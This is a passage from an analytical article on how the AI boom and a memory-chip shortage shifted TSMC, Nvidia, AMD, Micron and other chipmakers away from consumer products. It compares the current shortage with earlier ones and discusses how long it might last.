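The 2022 shares come from TSMC and those for 2024 and 2025 from Manufacturing Dive. Phones' share fell by almost half in four years, but TSMC's revenue from phone chips didn't fall. Total revenue grew 31.6% in 2025, according to TSMC (2026). Based on the shares, phone revenue grew about 9% and HPC revenue about 50%. In the third quarter of 2026, phone revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

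TSMC's revenue from phone chips rose from about $7.0 billion in the first quarter of 2022 to $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that increase is seasonal, because phone makers stock up before their fall launches. HPC revenue rose from $7.2 billion to $31.8 billion over the same period. Phones became a smaller part of TSMC's revenue because the rest of the company grew much faster, as happened with gaming at Nvidia up to FY26.

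TSMC responded to the AI boom by expanding its capacity. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei and finance chief Wendell Huang told investors that the company had raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC was also converting equipment from its older 5-nanometer process to the newer 3-nanometer one. Makers of top-end phones use these advanced processes too, so much of the new capacity could serve phones if AI demand fell.

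Wei also said TSMC had not raised prices the way memory makers had because its customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase. He joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's own margin was 66.4% in the third quarter. TSMC's restraint gives phone makers only limited help because they also need DRAM, and Wei warned that rising component prices were hurting consumer products in general.

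### Companies that kept selling to consumers

AMD's PC processors are the best example of a consumer business that grew despite the shortage. AMD's client and gaming revenue both rose 51% in 2025, to $10.6 billion and $3.9 billion respectively. Together they made up about 42% of AMD's $34.6 billion in total revenue. Client revenue kept growing in 2026, by 23% in the second quarter and 7% in the third. Some of the PC processors went into office computers, but AMD also sells them to gamers.

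AMD sells its PC processors without DRAM, so they avoid the problem that held up the Super cards. PC makers and owners buy the memory separately. Memory can still hurt processor sales, though, because nobody can use a processor without it. The slower growth in the third quarter suggests that buyers were starting to notice the cost of memory. AMD was planning for the PC market to shrink by at least 10% in 2027.

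Nvidia itself moved further into consumer PCs in 2026 with RTX Spark, and Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI built machines around it. Nvidia postponed new graphics cards in the same year that it entered a consumer market where it had barely competed before. RTX Spark also runs AI models, so it suits an AI company, but selling it to PC buyers would be an odd choice if Nvidia planned to give up on consumers.

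Smaller memory makers could sell to the customers that the big three neglect. The most obvious candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. In November 2025, shortly before Micron's announcement, it presented DDR5 memory fast enough for high-end PCs. Its modules could replace Crucial's in a desktop computer, but they could not help Nvidia directly because a graphics card designed for GDDR7 can't use DDR5.

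CXMT is also much smaller than the companies it would have to replace, and US export controls limit the manufacturing equipment it can buy. It has the same reasons as Micron to prefer data centers, since Chinese cloud companies need server memory too, and it has been developing HBM. CXMT and Taiwan's DRAM makers can ease the shortage of ordinary PC memory, but they are too small to end it, and higher prices could draw them toward servers as well.

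### The cases compared

The table leaves out the small memory makers and sets Nvidia's three shortages beside the other large companies.

| Case | What the company cut | Share of its revenue | Did short supply force it? | How easily could it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2017–18 | No product line; new cards launched | Gaming: 57% in FY18 | No cut to explain | Not needed |
| Nvidia, 2020–22 | No product line; new cards launched | Gaming: 46% in FY22 | No cut to explain | Not needed |
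| Nvidia, 2026 | The Super refresh and, reportedly, some RTX 50 production | Gaming: 7% in FY26 | Partly; memory was scarce and expensive, but Nvidia could choose how to use it | Easily, if it can get affordable 3 GB chips |
| Micron, 2025–26 | The Crucial brand | No figure in the announcement | Partly; wafers were limited, but Micron chose its customers | Without new factories, but it would have to rebuild a retail business |
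| AMD, 2026 | No product line; gaming revenue fell | Gaming: 6%, down from 14% a year earlier | Mostly a fall in sales, by AMD's account | Depends on console and PC buyers |
| TSMC, 2022–26 | No product line; phone revenue grew | Smartphones: 21%, down from 40% | No cut to explain | Phone and AI chips can share much of its capacity |

Of the companies discussed here, only Nvidia and Micron withdrew or held back a consumer product. The decision to launch no new graphics card was Nvidia's own, but the change in its revenue is part of an industry trend. Data centers became the main source of growth at both Nvidia and AMD, as high-performance computing did at TSMC.

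Comparing Nvidia with Valve helps show how much of that decision came from a preference for AI. On February 5, 2026, the day The Information published its article, Valve said it had to reconsider the release date and price of its Steam Machine, a living-room gaming computer, because memory and other parts were scarce and expensive. *NVIDIA Delays New Gaming GPU Launch Amid Memory Chip Shortage* (Santra, 2026) reported both delays together. Valve sells no AI accelerators, so it was not diverting memory to them. Its delay shows that cost and scarcity can hold up a gaming product without any decision to put AI first. Nvidia buys far more memory than Valve, though, so it was in a better position to get what it needed.

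These companies are not independent examples, because they all faced the same surge in AI spending. They also do business with each other, as TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, and Micron supplies Nvidia with memory. Four of the table's six rows describe one event from different places in the supply chain, so the table contains fewer than six independent pieces of evidence for an industry trend.

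The choice of cases also exaggerates the retreat from consumers. Micron and Nvidia attracted attention because they discontinued or postponed consumer products, while a company that keeps selling the same memory modules makes no headlines. Samsung, for example, still sold memory and storage drives under its own name when Micron closed Crucial. A fairer test would count how many of the large chipmakers with a consumer business in mid-2025 had discontinued or postponed a consumer product by the end of 2026.

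### How long the change might last

Both earlier shortages eased when demand fell. Mining stopped being profitable, and in 2022 people were also buying fewer PCs after the pandemic. Card prices fell within months, and both times Nvidia had more gaming chips than it could easily sell.

Chipmakers expect this shortage to last much longer. Intel expected no improvement in 2027, and SK Hynix expected the shortage to continue until 2030, according to TechSpot. Wei told investors that demand for AI chips would probably stay strong until 2029 or 2030, but he would not rule out a dip before then.

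Wei also gave a reason to be careful with such forecasts. Wei said TSMC's customers try to tell the truth about how many chips they need, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If several AI companies each plan to win the same business, their orders add up to more chips than the market can use. TSMC therefore checks on data center construction to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

A fall in AI demand would probably help gamers more slowly than the end of a mining boom. Miners could stop buying cards from one week to the next, while Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have signed memory contracts that run for years. Memory makers would also need some months to move wafers from HBM back to GDDR7. Nvidia and its board partners would then have to build new cards, whereas in 2022 gamers could buy used RTX 3080s from miners who no longer needed them.
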